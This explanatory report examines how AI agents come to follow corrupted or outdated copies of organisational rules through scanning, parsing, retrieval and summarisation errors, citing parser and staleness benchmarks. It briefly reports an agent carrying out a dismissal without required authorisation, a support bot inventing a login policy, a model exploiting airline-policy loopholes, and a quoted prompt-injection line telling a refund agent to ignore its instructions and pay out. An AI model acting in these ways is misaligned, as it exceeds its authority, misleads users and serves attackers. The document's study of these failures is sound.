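# When AI agents obey corrupted copies of their rules

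## The path from a written rule to the text an agent obeys

An AI agent is a computer program in which a large language model (LLM), software trained on huge amounts of text to read and write, decides what to do next and does it. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* briefly defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The tools are functions that look up an order, send an email or pay out money. The model calls one, reads the result, and chooses the next call until it judges the job finished. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists the model, tools and instructions as an agent's three components. It gives refund approval as a typical job for an agent, because such decisions depend on exceptions and context that fixed programs handle badly.

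Organisations write down how they want jobs done in policies, handbooks and procedures, and they expect an agent to comply. But the agent usually works from a processed version of these documents, which may have passed through a scanner, a file converter, a search system and another model's summary. Any of these steps can change a rule, and an agent that follows instructions well will then do the wrong thing. The *authoritative text* is the version of a rule that the responsible people approved and that is now in force. The *operative copy* is the version the agent reads when it acts.

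The running example is an invented shop whose refund policy reads, "Refunds over $500 must not be issued without a manager's approval. Requests must be made within 30 days of delivery." A customer asks for $900 back on a camera that arrived twelve days ago. Under the policy, the agent must get a manager's approval before it pays.

### From the approved document to the model's input

The rule starts in a document, often a long one, that somebody with authority has approved. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents follow company handbooks. For realism, it uses handbooks of 20 to 124 pages in PDF, Word and web-page formats. Its simulated companies also have old versions of files, and two tasks include a superseded copy of the handbook itself. The agent has to find the right file and extract its text before it can follow any of the rules.

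If the company has only a scan, software must first convert the image of the text into machine-readable characters, a process called *optical character recognition* (OCR). A Word file or an ordinary PDF already contains characters, but it still needs *parsing*, which turns the file into plain text, tables and headings that a model can read. Files also record colours, lines through deleted text, and proposed or accepted edits, and a parser keeps some of this and drops the rest. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) write in *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* that an agent "reads whatever an ingestion layer hands it", the ingestion layer being all the software between the file and the model. They found deliberate red text or highlighting in 32.8% of about 6,460 real policy documents, so authors do use the kind of formatting that parsers tend to discard. The conversion still reports success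 and the text looks complete, so nothing in the process signals the loss.

A single policy may fit whole into a model's input, but a large organisation's full set of rules usually will not, so software cuts the parsed text into passages and stores them in an index. OpenAI's *Retrieval* describes a service that by default cuts files into passages of 800 tokens, each sharing 400 tokens with the next. A token is a word or part of one, and 800 tokens are roughly 600 English words. The overlap makes a cut less likely to separate a rule from its exception. *Policy Central* (2026), which describes a system for finding conflicts among police policies, reports 19,737 passages from about 84 documents of one department. Those passages keep the source wording, but the system also uses a small language model to rewrite each document as a list of one-sentence requirements. Any requirement that this model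 misses will not reach the component that reads the list.

*Retrieval* means searching stored documents for passages and placing them in the model's input. The search commonly relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. In OpenAI's example, the question "When did we go to the moon?" matches best with a sentence about the first lunar landing in 1969, though the two share no keywords. An agent can therefore find the refund rule when the customer has written only "money back". But because the search compares meaning, a withdrawn refund rule can match the question as closely as the current one. OpenAI also warns that results may include content from a deleted file for a short period after its removal.

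A model's *context* is everything it reads before it produces its next step, including the developer's instructions, the customer's message, the results of earlier tool calls and retrieved passages. Some developers load the rules into the context at the start, some let the agent fetch them when it needs them, and Anthropic does both in Claude Code, its programming agent. Developers may also base the agent's instructions on existing policy documents. OpenAI recommends this, suggests that a model can do the rewriting, and provides a sample prompt that turns a help-centre article into a numbered list. An agent built this way is working from a paraphrase of the policy as soon as it starts running.

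The context has a maximum length, and a long task can fill it. The usual remedy is *compaction*, which replaces the working history with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue. Anthropic's engineers caution that overly aggressive compaction can lose "subtle but critical context whose importance only becomes apparent later". The approval rule could easily be such a detail. If the shop's agent reads it in the morning and then handles forty refunds of under $100, the rule won't have affected any of them, and a summariser has little reason to keep it. The operative copy can therefore change mid-job, hours after the agent read a correct one.

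### What counts as a corrupted copy

Let *I* be what the authors meant, *A* the authoritative text and *C* the operative copy. Each can serve as a function that takes a situation *s* and an action *a* and returns one of two verdicts, "allow" or "forbid". (Duties fit this scheme too, since to require one action is to forbid the alternatives.) The *copy gap* is the set of situation-action pairs on which the authoritative text and the operative copy disagree:

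copy gap = { (*s*, *a*) : *A*(*s*, *a*) ≠ *C*(*s*, *a*) }

The *drafting gap* is the same set for the authors' meaning and the authoritative text, and it exists before anyone copies anything:

drafting gap = { (*s*, *a*) : *I*(*s*, *a*) ≠ *A*(*s*, *a*) }

Both definitions take their form from *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), which uses it for the distance between a written policy and the true requirement. A *corrupted copy* is an operative copy with a copy gap caused by an error in copying, converting, selecting or summarising. In the camera example, with no approval on record, the authoritative text forbids the action "pay $900 now". If the operative copy allows it, that pair of situation and action belongs to the copy gap.

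Because there are only two verdicts, the operative copy departs from what the authors meant on any pair that lies in exactly one of the two gaps. If a pair lies in both, the errors cancel. For example, if the shop's managers meant $5,000 and typed $500, a scanner that adds a zero restores the intended limit by luck. The copy is still corrupted, since nobody approved a limit of $5,000. Anyone who has both texts can look for a copy gap by comparing them, but finding a drafting gap takes someone who knows what the authors meant.

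The definition counts changed verdicts, and the number of changed characters is a poor guide to how many there are. If a copy says "80 days" instead of "30 days", only one character differs, but the copy gives the wrong verdict on every request from day 31 to day 80. The sentence "Refnuds ovr $500 must not be isued withuot a manger's aproval" has six misspelt words but no copy gap, provided the model understands it as a person would. A score based on matching characters would still rate a whole page of such harmless misspellings as a worse copy than the page with "80 days".

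Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2026) argue in *ParseBench*, a test of parsing software, that earlier benchmarks penalize small formatting differences and miss errors that matter to an agent, such as an interest rate of 2.0% that comes out as 0.2%. They work for a company that sells the parser ranked first in their test, but their criticism of the earlier benchmarks holds regardless of the ranking.

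Gaps also differ in how much damage they do. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports a related experiment, although it tested a record of progress rather than a policy. Random errors were put into the record from which an agent learned which steps of a job were done. In runs with just one error, a step wrongly marked as done ruined all 12 runs, while a dropped link in the record ruined none of 16. Most of the damage came from the agent silently obeying a wrong directive. The counts are small, but they suggest checking whether a corruption affects a decision the agent will actually face. For example, a shop that sells nothing over $400 could lose an approval rule for larger amounts without any effect.

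### Six corruptions of the refund rule

Suppose the shop's policy once also said "Opened items cannot be refunded", and the managers deleted that sentence last year. The table shows how an obedient agent behaves, where "obedient" means that it does what its operative copy requires without asking questions.

| Change | Wording in the operative copy | What an obedient agent does |
|---|---|---|
| "not" lost | "Refunds over $500 must be issued without a manager's approval." | Pays the $900 at once, and avoids asking a manager even if one is free |
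| $500 read as $5,000 | "Refunds over $5,000 must not be issued without a manager's approval." | Pays anything up to $5,000 with no approval |
| 30 read as 80 | "Requests must be made within 80 days of delivery." | Accepts requests from day 31 to day 80 |
| Older version retrieved | "Requests must be made within 60 days of delivery." | Accepts requests from day 31 to day 60 |
| Approval sentence missing | "Requests must be made within 30 days of delivery." | Pays any amount to anyone who asks in time |
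| Struck-out sentence restored | Both current sentences, and "Opened items cannot be refunded." | Turns away customers who have opened the box |

The camera refund goes out without approval whether the copied rule has lost the word "not", gained an extra zero or lost a whole sentence. Someone who sees only the payment cannot tell which error occurred, but some of these errors are easier to spot in the copy itself. A reader who knows shops would question an order to pay large refunds *without* approval, just as readers of a Bible from London's royal printers in 1631 could see that a "not" was missing from the commandment against adultery. A limit of $5,000 would only seem generous, and a missing sentence leaves nothing on the page to look odd.

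The 60-day version is a *stale copy*, a corrupted copy that accurately reproduces text no longer in force. Outdated text has already misled people through AI tools. Amazon has attributed one incident partly to an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an old internal wiki.

A restored sentence appears when a parser keeps struck-through words but drops the strikethrough. Zhang and colleagues list strikethrough among the meaningful formatting that parsers often lose. Parsers can also mishandle tracked edits. Zhao and colleagues discovered that their own parser had been discarding accepted revisions, which were the wording in force. For the shop, the restored sentence is the only corruption in the table that makes the agent stricter. The managers may also hear about it soonest, because customers are much more likely to complain when a shop wrongly refuses them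 than when it wrongly pays them.

### Disobedience, invention, bad drafting and tampering

An agent can issue an unapproved $900 refund even when its operative copy of the rule is intact. To find the cause, an investigator has to compare the agent's action with that copy, then the copy with the authoritative text, and then that text with what its writers meant.

If the operative copy was sound and the agent acted against it, the failure is disobedience. In one task from Panavas and colleagues, the handbook forbids starting an involuntary dismissal without written authorisation from one of two named people. An executive who is not one of them emails an order for a dismissal. In one trial, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 searched for the authorisation, found that none existed, and carried out the dismissal anyway. Such failures are common. In July 2026, the best of thirty model configurations met every requirement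 in only 36.2% of trials. Training agents to follow the text in front of them more closely should raise that figure, but it would not fix a corrupted copy and might well make an agent follow one more reliably.

Sometimes an agent cites a rule that no one wrote. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reported that users of the programming tool Cursor were logged out when they switched devices. The company's support bot, which signed itself "Sam", told them that this was expected under a new login policy, which the bot had made up.

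A badly drafted rule can be copied perfectly and still fail, because its wording doesn't express what its writer intended. Anthropic described a case in the system card, or safety and capability report, for its model Claude Opus 4.5. A simulated airline's policy barred changes to basic economy bookings. The model changed customers' dates by cancelling and rebooking, or by upgrading the cabin first and then changing the flight, both of which the wording allowed. Stating the policy's purpose more explicitly stopped this. Better drafting would not help the shop, because its policy was clear until the scanner corrupted it.

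Tampering can produce the same wrong text as an accident, but it is deliberate. OpenAI gives the example of a customer message that tells a refund agent to ignore all previous instructions and pay $1,000 into the sender's account. An attacker chooses wording that serves a purpose and can try again when it fails. Scanning errors, such as reading a 3 as an 8, affect harmless words as readily as they affect a refund limit.

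## Scanning and parsing errors that change what a rule says

To turn a page into text, software has to find the writing, work out its reading order, recognise the characters and rebuild any tables. A mistake at any of these steps can change what a rule says. Some parsers use a separate program for each step. Others use a *vision-language model* (VLM), a model that takes images as well as text, to write out the whole page at once.

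*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) tests 58 models on a new benchmark, PureDocBench, and prints many of the mistakes they made beside the original page. In *ParseBench-2*, Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list 240 kinds of parsing error, which they inserted into correct text to test whether scoring methods would detect them. Their list covers a wider range of errors than the PureDocBench examples, but it doesn't show how often parsers make each one.

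### From page to text, step by step

Many PDFs carry a *text layer* of stored characters, which a parser can copy without processing the page image. These characters can differ from what a person sees on the screen. The DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* describes a 317-page Canadian inquiry report in which the visible page was correct but the text layer was not. Capital V, I and X appeared there as small letters about 175 times, so that "COVID-19" became "COvID-19", and several words were run together. The consortium, which works on accessible reading formats, had planned to use this text layer as the correct version when it judged other tools. A small "v" does no harm to a policy, but the same kind of fault in the digits would. A manager who opened the PDF to check the refund limit would see the right number while the agent worked from the wrong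 one.

If the parser works from the image, it first divides the page into regions such as paragraphs, headings and tables. Any paragraph it fails to detect is lost. On one official record in PureDocBench, a parser kept the label "REGISTRAR" and the number next to it but left out the filing statement with its date. The shop's approval rule could disappear in the same way from a page that otherwise reads normally.

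The parser must then put the regions in order. On a two-column page, it may read straight across and join each line on the left to its neighbour on the right. The result is usually nonsense, so it is easy to notice. A misplaced footnote is harder to spot. Suppose the shop's 30-day rule had a footnote, "Except for gift cards", and the parser moved it up into the approval rule: "Refunds over $500 must not be issued, except for gift cards, without a manager's approval." All these words are on the page, but the exception now belongs to a different rule, and an agent could refund a $900 gift card without asking anyone. Parsers are still weak at reading order. GLM-5.3-Flash has the best overall score in PureDocBench, but that score excludes reading order, on which the model gets only 60 out of 100.

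Recognition turns the shapes in each region into characters. One parser in PureDocBench read an authentication timeout of 30,000 milliseconds as 300,000, so half a minute became five minutes. Other parsers changed a conversion rate from 26% to 20%, the year a contract took effect, and a cargo total from $426,370 to $420,370. The cargo page also gave the total in words, which the parser copied correctly. The contract image was degraded, but the other three pages were clean.

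The ParseBench-2 list also includes errors that would reverse a rule, where "not", "no" or "never" is dropped, or "not" is added after a word such as "is" or "can". In PureDocBench, a parser similarly changed a formula by adding a minus sign that was not on the page. Small raised characters can also cause errors. If a parser reads a footnote mark as part of the number before it, a limit of $500 with footnote 1 becomes $5001.

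The meaning of a number in a table depends on its row and column headings. If a parser skips an empty cell, every later value in that row can shift one column to the left. In a table of refund limits by job, shop assistants might then get the supervisors' limit. One price quotation in PureDocBench required a payment of 40% on delivery of the hardware and 20% on acceptance of the project, but a parser attached the 20% to delivery. Another parser dropped the $3,845.00 total from a medical bill and widened the label next to it to fill the row, so there was no visible gap.

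Formatting can also determine which words are in force. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) describes a contract with a 60-day deadline and a penalty of $2,000 a day, where the earlier terms of ninety days and $5,000 are crossed out but still legible. The OCR software got every character right but dropped the strikethrough lines, producing "ninety (90) sixty (60) days" and "$5,000 $2,000 per day". A language model given this text attributed the doubled terms to "drafting errors". Doubled numbers are at least a sign that something is wrong. When an author strikes out a whole sentence, as the shop did with its old rule on opened items, and the software drops the line, nothing in the text shows that the sentence was deleted.

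A parser that left out the struck-through words would give the agent the right rule. Doulcet and colleagues count this omission as a debatable error because it removes the record of what the author deleted. That record matters to a lawyer comparing drafts, but hardly at all to an agent that needs the current terms.

### Visible garbage and fluent mistakes

Older OCR software matches shapes without using a language model to judge which words are likely, so its mistakes are often obvious. *MultiOCR-QA* (Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Swiss text in which "Tagsatzungsgesandtschaft", a parliamentary delegation, became "Lagsatzungsgesandtschaft", which is not a word. The paper tested language models on about 60,000 questions, most of them generated by language models, about old English, French and German documents. The models tested answered less well from the raw OCR text than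 from a corrected version. Such errors do harm, but a spellchecker or anyone reading the page can find many of them.

VLMs make a different sort of mistake, which is to edit the text they are copying. The DAISY Consortium ran its inquiry report through nine tools and checked the differences against the printed page. ABBYY FineReader 14, a traditional OCR program, kept the author's wording and even the typing errors. It made seven mistakes in about 68,000 words, all with accented or foreign letters, and only one after the testers switched on French. The tools with a language model also misread few characters, but they made edits that the consortium calls "silent normalization".

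Many of the edits were harmless, such as correcting the misprint "theme" to "them". Others changed the meaning:

- Marker turned "denturist", a person who makes and fits dentures, into "dentist" in all seven runs.
- Mistral OCR turned the place name Portapique into "Portuguese" in all five runs, several times in each.
- Equalify Reflow turned Highway 4 into Highway 2 in one run out of five.
- PaddleOCR-VL turned "disserved" into "dissolved".

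The first of these edits would change the rule in a health plan that pays for dentists but not for denturists, and a spellchecker would not flag the error. The consortium thinks PaddleOCR-VL probably makes such edits because it favours more common wording. If so, unusual rules are at more risk than ordinary ones.

The testers got better results when they firmly told Google's Gemini Flash to transcribe character for character and leave errors alone. In each of five runs, it then made at most two changes, all to grammar or spelling. This is encouraging for ordinary prose, but the evidence comes from one clearly printed document. The comparison also left out tables and paragraphs under 100 characters, so it would have excluded the shop's 30-day rule if that were printed as its own paragraph.

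Clean-looking errors are older than language models. In 2013 the computer scientist David Kriesel reported in a blog post that Xerox copiers were changing digits in scanned documents. On one building plan, three rooms of different sizes were all marked 14.13 square metres. Image compression caused the fault, which appeared even with OCR switched off. To save space, the machine stored one image of a small patch of the page and reused it for similar patches, so the wrong digits were as sharp as the right ones. Xerox issued a software fix.

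### How ParseBench-2 scores a wrong digit

Parser tests have commonly scored how closely the output matches the correct text. One widely used method counts the characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the output, and divides by the length of the text. On a page of 3,000 characters, misreading a $500 limit as $800 takes one replacement to fix, so the output is still 99.97% correct. The same error lowers the score even less on a longer page.

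A similarity score can favor a parser that loses a rule over one that moves it. On a page from an annual report, Doulcet and colleagues found that an output with a sidebar in the wrong place scored 63.8 out of 100 for similarity, while one with the sidebar missing scored 81.9. They are equally critical of the first ParseBench, which comes from the same company. A table of 459 cells with ten wrong numbers received 98.7 on its table score. An output from Mistral OCR that contained a table of percentages found nowhere on the page received 98.6 on its text score, as did an output without that table. ParseBench-2 scores the two outputs 58.7 and 100.

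ParseBench-2 came out in November 2026 and covers 4,317 pages from 2,645 documents. Its designers first made one change at a time to a correct output and set a target for how much each kind of error should lower the score. Coding agents then rewrote the scoring programs until the results came closer to those targets, and people reviewed each revision. The targets depend on the error's severity, which has four levels.

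| Level | What the change does | Required fall, out of 100 | Kinds of change | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Can mislead a reader | At least 10 | 87 | "Not" lost, wrong digit, strikethrough lost, headings swapped |
| Major | Loses or misplaces content and leaves a visible gap | At least 5 | 71 | Phrase omitted, footnote moved into a sentence |
| Minor | Leaves the meaning intact | 1 to 25 | 58 | Spelling mistake |
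| Benign | Gives the same information in another form | None | 90 | Extra blank lines, different table markup |

The other 24 kinds of error are debatable ones, which do not count towards the results.

For five of the six skills it tests, the benchmark works out two numbers for each page and keeps the lower one:

*S* = min(*m*, *c*)

Here *m* measures how much of the content the parser recovered, and *c* is a ceiling that comes down with each serious error:

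*c* = 1 − 0.10 × critical errors − 0.05 × major errors − 0.01 × minor errors

The ceiling cannot fall below zero, and minor errors can lower it by no more than 0.15 in total. The first error at each severity level always lowers the ceiling by the full amount, but on long pages, later critical and major errors lower it by less. Five wrong numbers on a 300-token page reduce the ceiling to 50 out of 100. On a 1,200-token page, the last four each count a third as much, so the ceiling is 76.7. The score is the lower of *m* and *c* because, with an average, a parser could make up for a wrong limit by copying the rest of the page well.

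In one worked example, which is close to the shop's policy, a parser reads "30 days" as "60 days" in an insurance notice of 56 tokens. This counts as one critical error, so *c* is 90. The notice is so short that the wrong number also makes up a good part of its content, which lowers *m*, and therefore the score, to 83.2. On a long page with many numbers, the same error would hardly change *m*, and the ceiling *c* would set the score.

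The new scores follow the targets much more closely than the old ones. For formatting, they fall by the required amount in 96% of the tests with a critical error, compared with 5% for the first ParseBench. This is partly because the designers tuned the scores on the same tests. The levels also reflect the designers' judgement of what matters to a reader, and an agent that applies rules has somewhat different needs. They rate a missing phrase of three to eight words, such as "without a manager's approval", as major rather than critical, and do the same for mistaking "or" for "of". Anyone choosing a parser for policy documents can raise these penalties without running the parsers again, because the benchmark records the errors separately from the penalties.

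### How well current parsers do

Doulcet and colleagues work at LlamaIndex, which sells LlamaParse. LlamaParse comes first with 90.1 out of 100, ahead of the best general-purpose model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with 85.7 and the best open-weight model with 77.1. The company chose the error levels, wrote the scoring programs and corrected the reference answers, so its first place is weak evidence that LlamaParse is the best. Claude may be better at reading written rules, since it leads on plain text by 92.7 to 90.3. The overall score averages six skills, and one of them, reading charts, accounts for about three of the 4.4 points between LlamaParse and Claude.

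A parser could make one critical error on every page, copy everything else perfectly, and still get a text score as high as 90. This isn't typical, because real averages mix clean pages with badly damaged ones, but a parser that scores around 90 could still get many limits wrong in a 100-page handbook.

PureDocBench reports lower scores and measures how much they depend on image quality. It uses 1,475 pages that language models generated as web code, so the exact content of each page is known. Each page has three images: a clean one, one with simulated damage such as uneven lighting, and one that has been through a real camera, photocopier or messaging app. The best model averages 79.7 over the three sets, and the mean for all 58 models is 63.8. Compared with clean images, scores fall by an average of 3.3 points with simulated damage and 11.6 with real captures. Part of the second drop is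 unavoidable, because human checkers could not read 83 of the real captures.

These figures are not directly comparable with those from ParseBench-2. PureDocBench still relies on similarity scores and acknowledges that they need to capture omissions better. Its individual cases are more useful for judging the risk to a rule. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro read a growth rate of +11% as 112% on the image with simulated damage, but read it correctly on both the clean image and the real capture. A company therefore cannot assume that only its worst scans contain wrong numbers.

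Doulcet and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 5.5, a small language model, which of two outputs was better, using a prompt that another company had published. The model usually preferred a correct output to a faulty one. When both had errors, it picked the one with the more serious error in 29% of comparisons. It also often preferred one output to another when they differed only in harmless formatting. The test used one page per kind of error and asked once per comparison, and a stronger model with a better prompt might do well. Still, the result suggests caution about using a small model as an automatic judge, particularly if every available copy of a policy contains errors.

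### When software answers from the parsed text

A parsing score does not show what happens when other software uses the text. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* makes this point about its own scores, and Doulcet and colleagues leave the question to future work. In a May 2026 study, Sun and colleagues measured the answers produced from parsed text.

The researchers started with 10,000 real documents from 12 industries and chose 570, totaling 3,402 pages, to cover 11 difficult page types. Ten OCR systems converted the documents, and human annotators prepared a corrected version for comparison. Software then cut every version into passages of up to 256 tokens, a search selected ten of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5 answered questions from those ten. Another language model marked the answers. Only the converted text differed, so any difference in the results had to come from it.

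GPT-5 answered 89.8% of questions correctly from the perfect text and 73.5% from the OCR text, a loss of 16.2 points. Splitting the text into passages differently barely changed the loss. Its exact size is uncertain because the same paper elsewhere gives 100% for the perfect text. The differences between page types are more informative.

To find where the failures arose, Sun and colleagues measured *recall* as well as accuracy using the output of PaddleOCR-VL, the strongest of the ten systems on their benchmark. Recall measures whether the passages the search selected contain the evidence for the answer.

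| Type of page | Fall in recall (points) | Fall in correct answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Very wide or very long pages, such as planning charts and receipts | About 22 | 20 to 22 |
| Several columns | 19.6 | 32.0 |
| Tables that continue over a page break | 11.1 | 22.0 |
| Meaning carried by colour, underlining or strikethrough | 10.6 | 41.2 |

On very wide and very long pages, the search misses the evidence, so it never reaches the model, and answer scores fall by about as much as recall does. Pages with meaningful formatting fail mostly at the answering stage. The search usually finds the right passage, but the passage has lost the colour or line that showed how to read it. This case is the closest to an agent reading a corrupted rule. The 41-point loss probably overstates the danger for ordinary policies, though, because people wrote the questions for these pages by hand and made them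 refer to things like red notes and underlined words. A question about a red note is very hard to answer from text without colours. Columns and split tables cause losses at both stages.

Some damage mattered less than the OCR scores suggested. On pages with watermarks, the OCR systems averaged 80.5% but the answers averaged 90.2%, because GPT-5 could work out damaged words from the words around them. Context can correct a misspelt "approval" but not a refund limit with an extra zero, since $5,000 fits the sentence as well as $500 does.

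An alternative is to skip the conversion and show the model a picture of the page. When Sun and colleagues tried this, correct answers rose from 40.3% to 51.6% on pages with meaningful formatting, but fell from 73.5% to 52.9% across all types of page. *Lost in OCR Translation?* (Most, Winjum and colleagues, 2025) compared searching page images with searching OCR text on 4,196 documents from the US Department of Energy, many of them poor scans. OCR text worked better on kinds of document that the image model had not trained on, although the researchers had expected images to cope better with damage. Both studies used models that are now more than a year old, so pictures may do better today.

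Neither study let a model act on what it read. If a model tells someone that a contract's drafting is faulty, as happened with the struck-out terms, that person can check the original. An agent charging a supplier for late delivery has to do something with "$5,000 $2,000 per day". It could charge either amount or stop and ask, and tests of a model's answers don't measure how often it would do each.

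## Outdated rules that retrieval presents as current

A stale copy reproduces an old rule accurately, so someone who checks its words and numbers for errors will find none. Suppose the shop's managers cut the refund period from 60 days to 30 on 1 June. In late August, a customer asks for $80 back on headphones that arrived 45 days ago. The authoritative text forbids the refund, but an agent that has retrieved the old rule will pay it.

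### How an old rule stays in the system

Many companies keep old policies on purpose. The shop may need the 60-day version to settle a dispute over something a customer bought in May. If the old and current versions are both in the folder that the indexing software reads, both end up in the index.

After a file is changed, the index still contains the old passages until the indexing software runs again. A developer who pastes the refund rules into the agent's instructions creates the same problem, and the managers who later change the policy may not know this copy exists.

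Before a model answers, it computes a long list of numbers for each token it reads. A company that asks many questions about one document can store these numbers along with the text and reuse them, but they go out of date when the document changes. Recomputing them takes a lot of processing, so a company may prefer to keep the old numbers and add a correction beside them. Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. The test kept only questions that the model answered correctly from the corrected text and wrongly from the old one, so a perfect correction method would have fixed every answer.

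On questions that required combining two facts, a single correction fixed the answer about a third of the time. After 512 revisions, it did so less than a tenth of the time. The headphones request is this kind of question, because the agent has to combine the refund period with the delivery date. Corrections that named the question they answered worked more than nine times in ten, but false corrections worded that way worked nearly as often.

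Managers often amend a handbook by sending round a memo that changes one clause instead of reissuing the whole document. A memo that reads "In section 4, replace 60 with 30" doesn't mention refunds, so a search for the refund period may well find section 4 and miss the memo. The handbook's overall date doesn't help much either. *TimelyRAG* (2026) deals with rules that change by successive amendments, such as graduation requirements, where most of the text stays in force while a few clauses change. A search over such rules has to check whether each clause is still in force.

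It also isn't safe to prefer the newest file. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) points out that a document can override one published after it, because publication dates and effective dates differ. The shop's managers might publish the 30-day rule in April, to take effect in June, and then reissue the 60-day page in May with a corrected phone number. From June, the 60-day page is outdated even though it has the later date. An agent that follows the 30-day page before June will turn customers away too early. The shop may also let people who bought in May keep the old terms, so the 60-day rule would still apply to some requests in July.

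### Why a search barely tells 60 days from 30

The two stored sentences are "Requests must be made within 60 days of delivery" and the same sentence with 30. If a customer asks "How long after delivery can I get my money back?", a search that counts shared words finds "delivery" in both and scores them equally. An embedding search will give them slightly different scores, but the difference doesn't depend on which sentence is in force. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) uses almost the same example, a policy that changes from 30 days to 60, and notes that the question is about equally similar to both versions.

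A customer's wording can also make retrieval favor the outdated rule. A message that begins "I'm still inside your 60-day return period" matches the old sentence better than the current one. Models are also prone to accept such premises. *STALE* (2026) tests models on 400 scenarios in which something an assistant remembers has gone out of date, and reports that the models are highly susceptible to questions that presuppose the old information.

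A date or version number could help tell the two sentences apart, but these usually appear on a policy's cover page or in a header. When software splits the policy into passages, it can separate the rule from its date.

Xu tested this on 60 invented policy topics, such as parental leave and expense limits, each with four dated versions. A plain word-matching search ranked an outdated version first for 35% of questions about the current value. Adding a score for dates cut that to 6.7%. These figures are rough because the policies came from templates and Xu designed the system being tested.

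*VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) used real documents: 882 versions of software documentation and changelogs, and 355 versions of five amended UK Acts of Parliament. One example question is about a setting in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a programming library, but the setting first appeared in version 2.1. An ordinary search ranks the 2.0 page last of seven because all the later pages describe the setting, and the "2.0" in the question has little effect on the ranking.

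Four language models that relied on an ordinary search answered 34% to 58% of the software questions correctly, and 21% to 26% of the legal ones. The researchers then added a simple filter that identified which document and version a question was about and searched only there. The filter raised one model's software score from 40.5% to 85.5%, so most of that model's mistakes came from the search and not from misreading the results. The researchers chose many of the questions because they depend on versions, and an ordinary mix would produce fewer failures. But the shop's customers will never name a version of the policy, so a filter for them would have to determine which version is in force. It could do this with start and end dates stored with each fact, as *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes.

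Some information an agent needs isn't in any version of the rule. Neither refund sentence gives the date the period changed, which matters if someone bought just before 1 June. Without a separate record of changes, the systems that Stuhlmann and colleagues tested had to guess. About 88% of their failures on such software questions were confident wrong answers rather than admissions that they didn't know.

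Getting the current rule to the top of the results is not enough either. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) used 892 facts that change over time, such as a player's team, to compare a store that kept every version with one that followed a retention policy. Both stores returned the same statement first for every test question. But when the results carried no dates, the accuracy of the two models reading them differed between the stores by 29.5 and 65.6 points. Since the first result was the same, the difference must come from the results below it. The shop's agent could receive the 30-day rule first and still follow the 60-day rule in third place.

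### What an outdated document does to a right answer

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured how often an outdated document makes a model abandon a correct answer. They collected 317 reversals, cases where official guidance used to support one answer and now supports another, and traced each to official sources. For example, doctors used to give beta blockers routinely after a heart attack, even to patients whose hearts still pumped well. The reversals also include the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end a forty-year-old doctrine that judges should defer to government agencies on unclear laws.

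Each model first answered a question with no document. If it was right, it answered again with one outdated recommendation in its context, labelled with a year. The measure is a simple fraction:

share flipped = (right without the document, not right with it) ÷ (right without the document)

The measure excludes questions that a model got wrong at the start, so it captures only the harm the document did. A language model marked the answers, and its marks matched those of human markers on 92.5% of a sample of 200.

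In the neutral version of the test, the model received the old recommendation with no advice on how to use it. On medical questions, the recommendation flipped 30% of right answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 37% from Qwen2.5-7B, another small open-weight model. When the researchers added an instruction that included the words "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation", the shares rose to 66% and 75%. For each model, the instruction flipped 19 more answers out of about 50 and reversed none of the earlier flips.

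The second version is closer to how companies set up agents. A shop has good reason to tell its agent to follow the refund policy even if the agent disagrees with it, and the instruction works as long as the agent's copy of the policy is current.

| Subject | Reversals | Right answers flipped, four open-weight models | Right answers flipped, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 87 | 66% to 91% | 74 of 83 |
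| Law | 100 | 20% to 62% | 12 of 46 |
| Software | 60 | 17% to 35% | 2 of 18 |
| Platform policy | 70 | 41% to 54% | 2 of 15 |

The open-weight models in the table are a small and a large version each of Llama and Qwen, all instructed to follow the document. The large Llama had the worst result in medicine, so being larger did not protect a model. GPT-5.5 was far more accurate unaided, answering 92% to 100% of the questions correctly depending on the subject, yet it lost 74 of its 83 correct medical answers when given a single outdated document. It did much better on platform policy, the subject closest to a refund rule, but that result is based on only fifteen questions, too few to rely on.

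Making models more suspicious of documents in general would also make them benefit less from accurate ones. When Ahmed and colleagues supplied the current medical guidance instead, each of six open-weight models answered 86 or 87 of the 87 questions correctly, including nearly all those it had missed without help.

### Dates and end dates

The researchers also tested whether models can work out that a document has expired. For 50 of the reversals, they kept the old document and the question the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposedly answering. The model should give the old answer for dates before the guidance changed and the new answer for dates after. Given only the dates, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in 6 of the 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 7.

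When the text also showed when the old guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched in all 50. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 when a sentence gave this information and in all 50 when a small table did. The small versions of both models improved much less.

The poor result with dates alone is partly excusable. Guidance from 2019 may still hold in 2026, and a model that has no information about a change cannot infer it from the age of a page. A model is nearly always in that position with a company's private rules. Labeling the 60-day page "Policy of March 2024" would therefore do little to help the shop's agent, while "In force until 31 May 2026" would probably be enough for a strong model. But somebody has to add that end date to the old page, and a company that forgets to rebuild its index may well forget this too.

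Judging a document to be outdated did not reliably change a model's answer. In a separate test, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded. When told to follow the same documents while answering questions, it still failed on 35 of the 53 questions it had answered correctly without them. The model also labelled 39 of the 87 current documents as superseded, so its labels were poor. *STALE* similarly reports that recognising an outdated memory does not imply acting on the updated belief.

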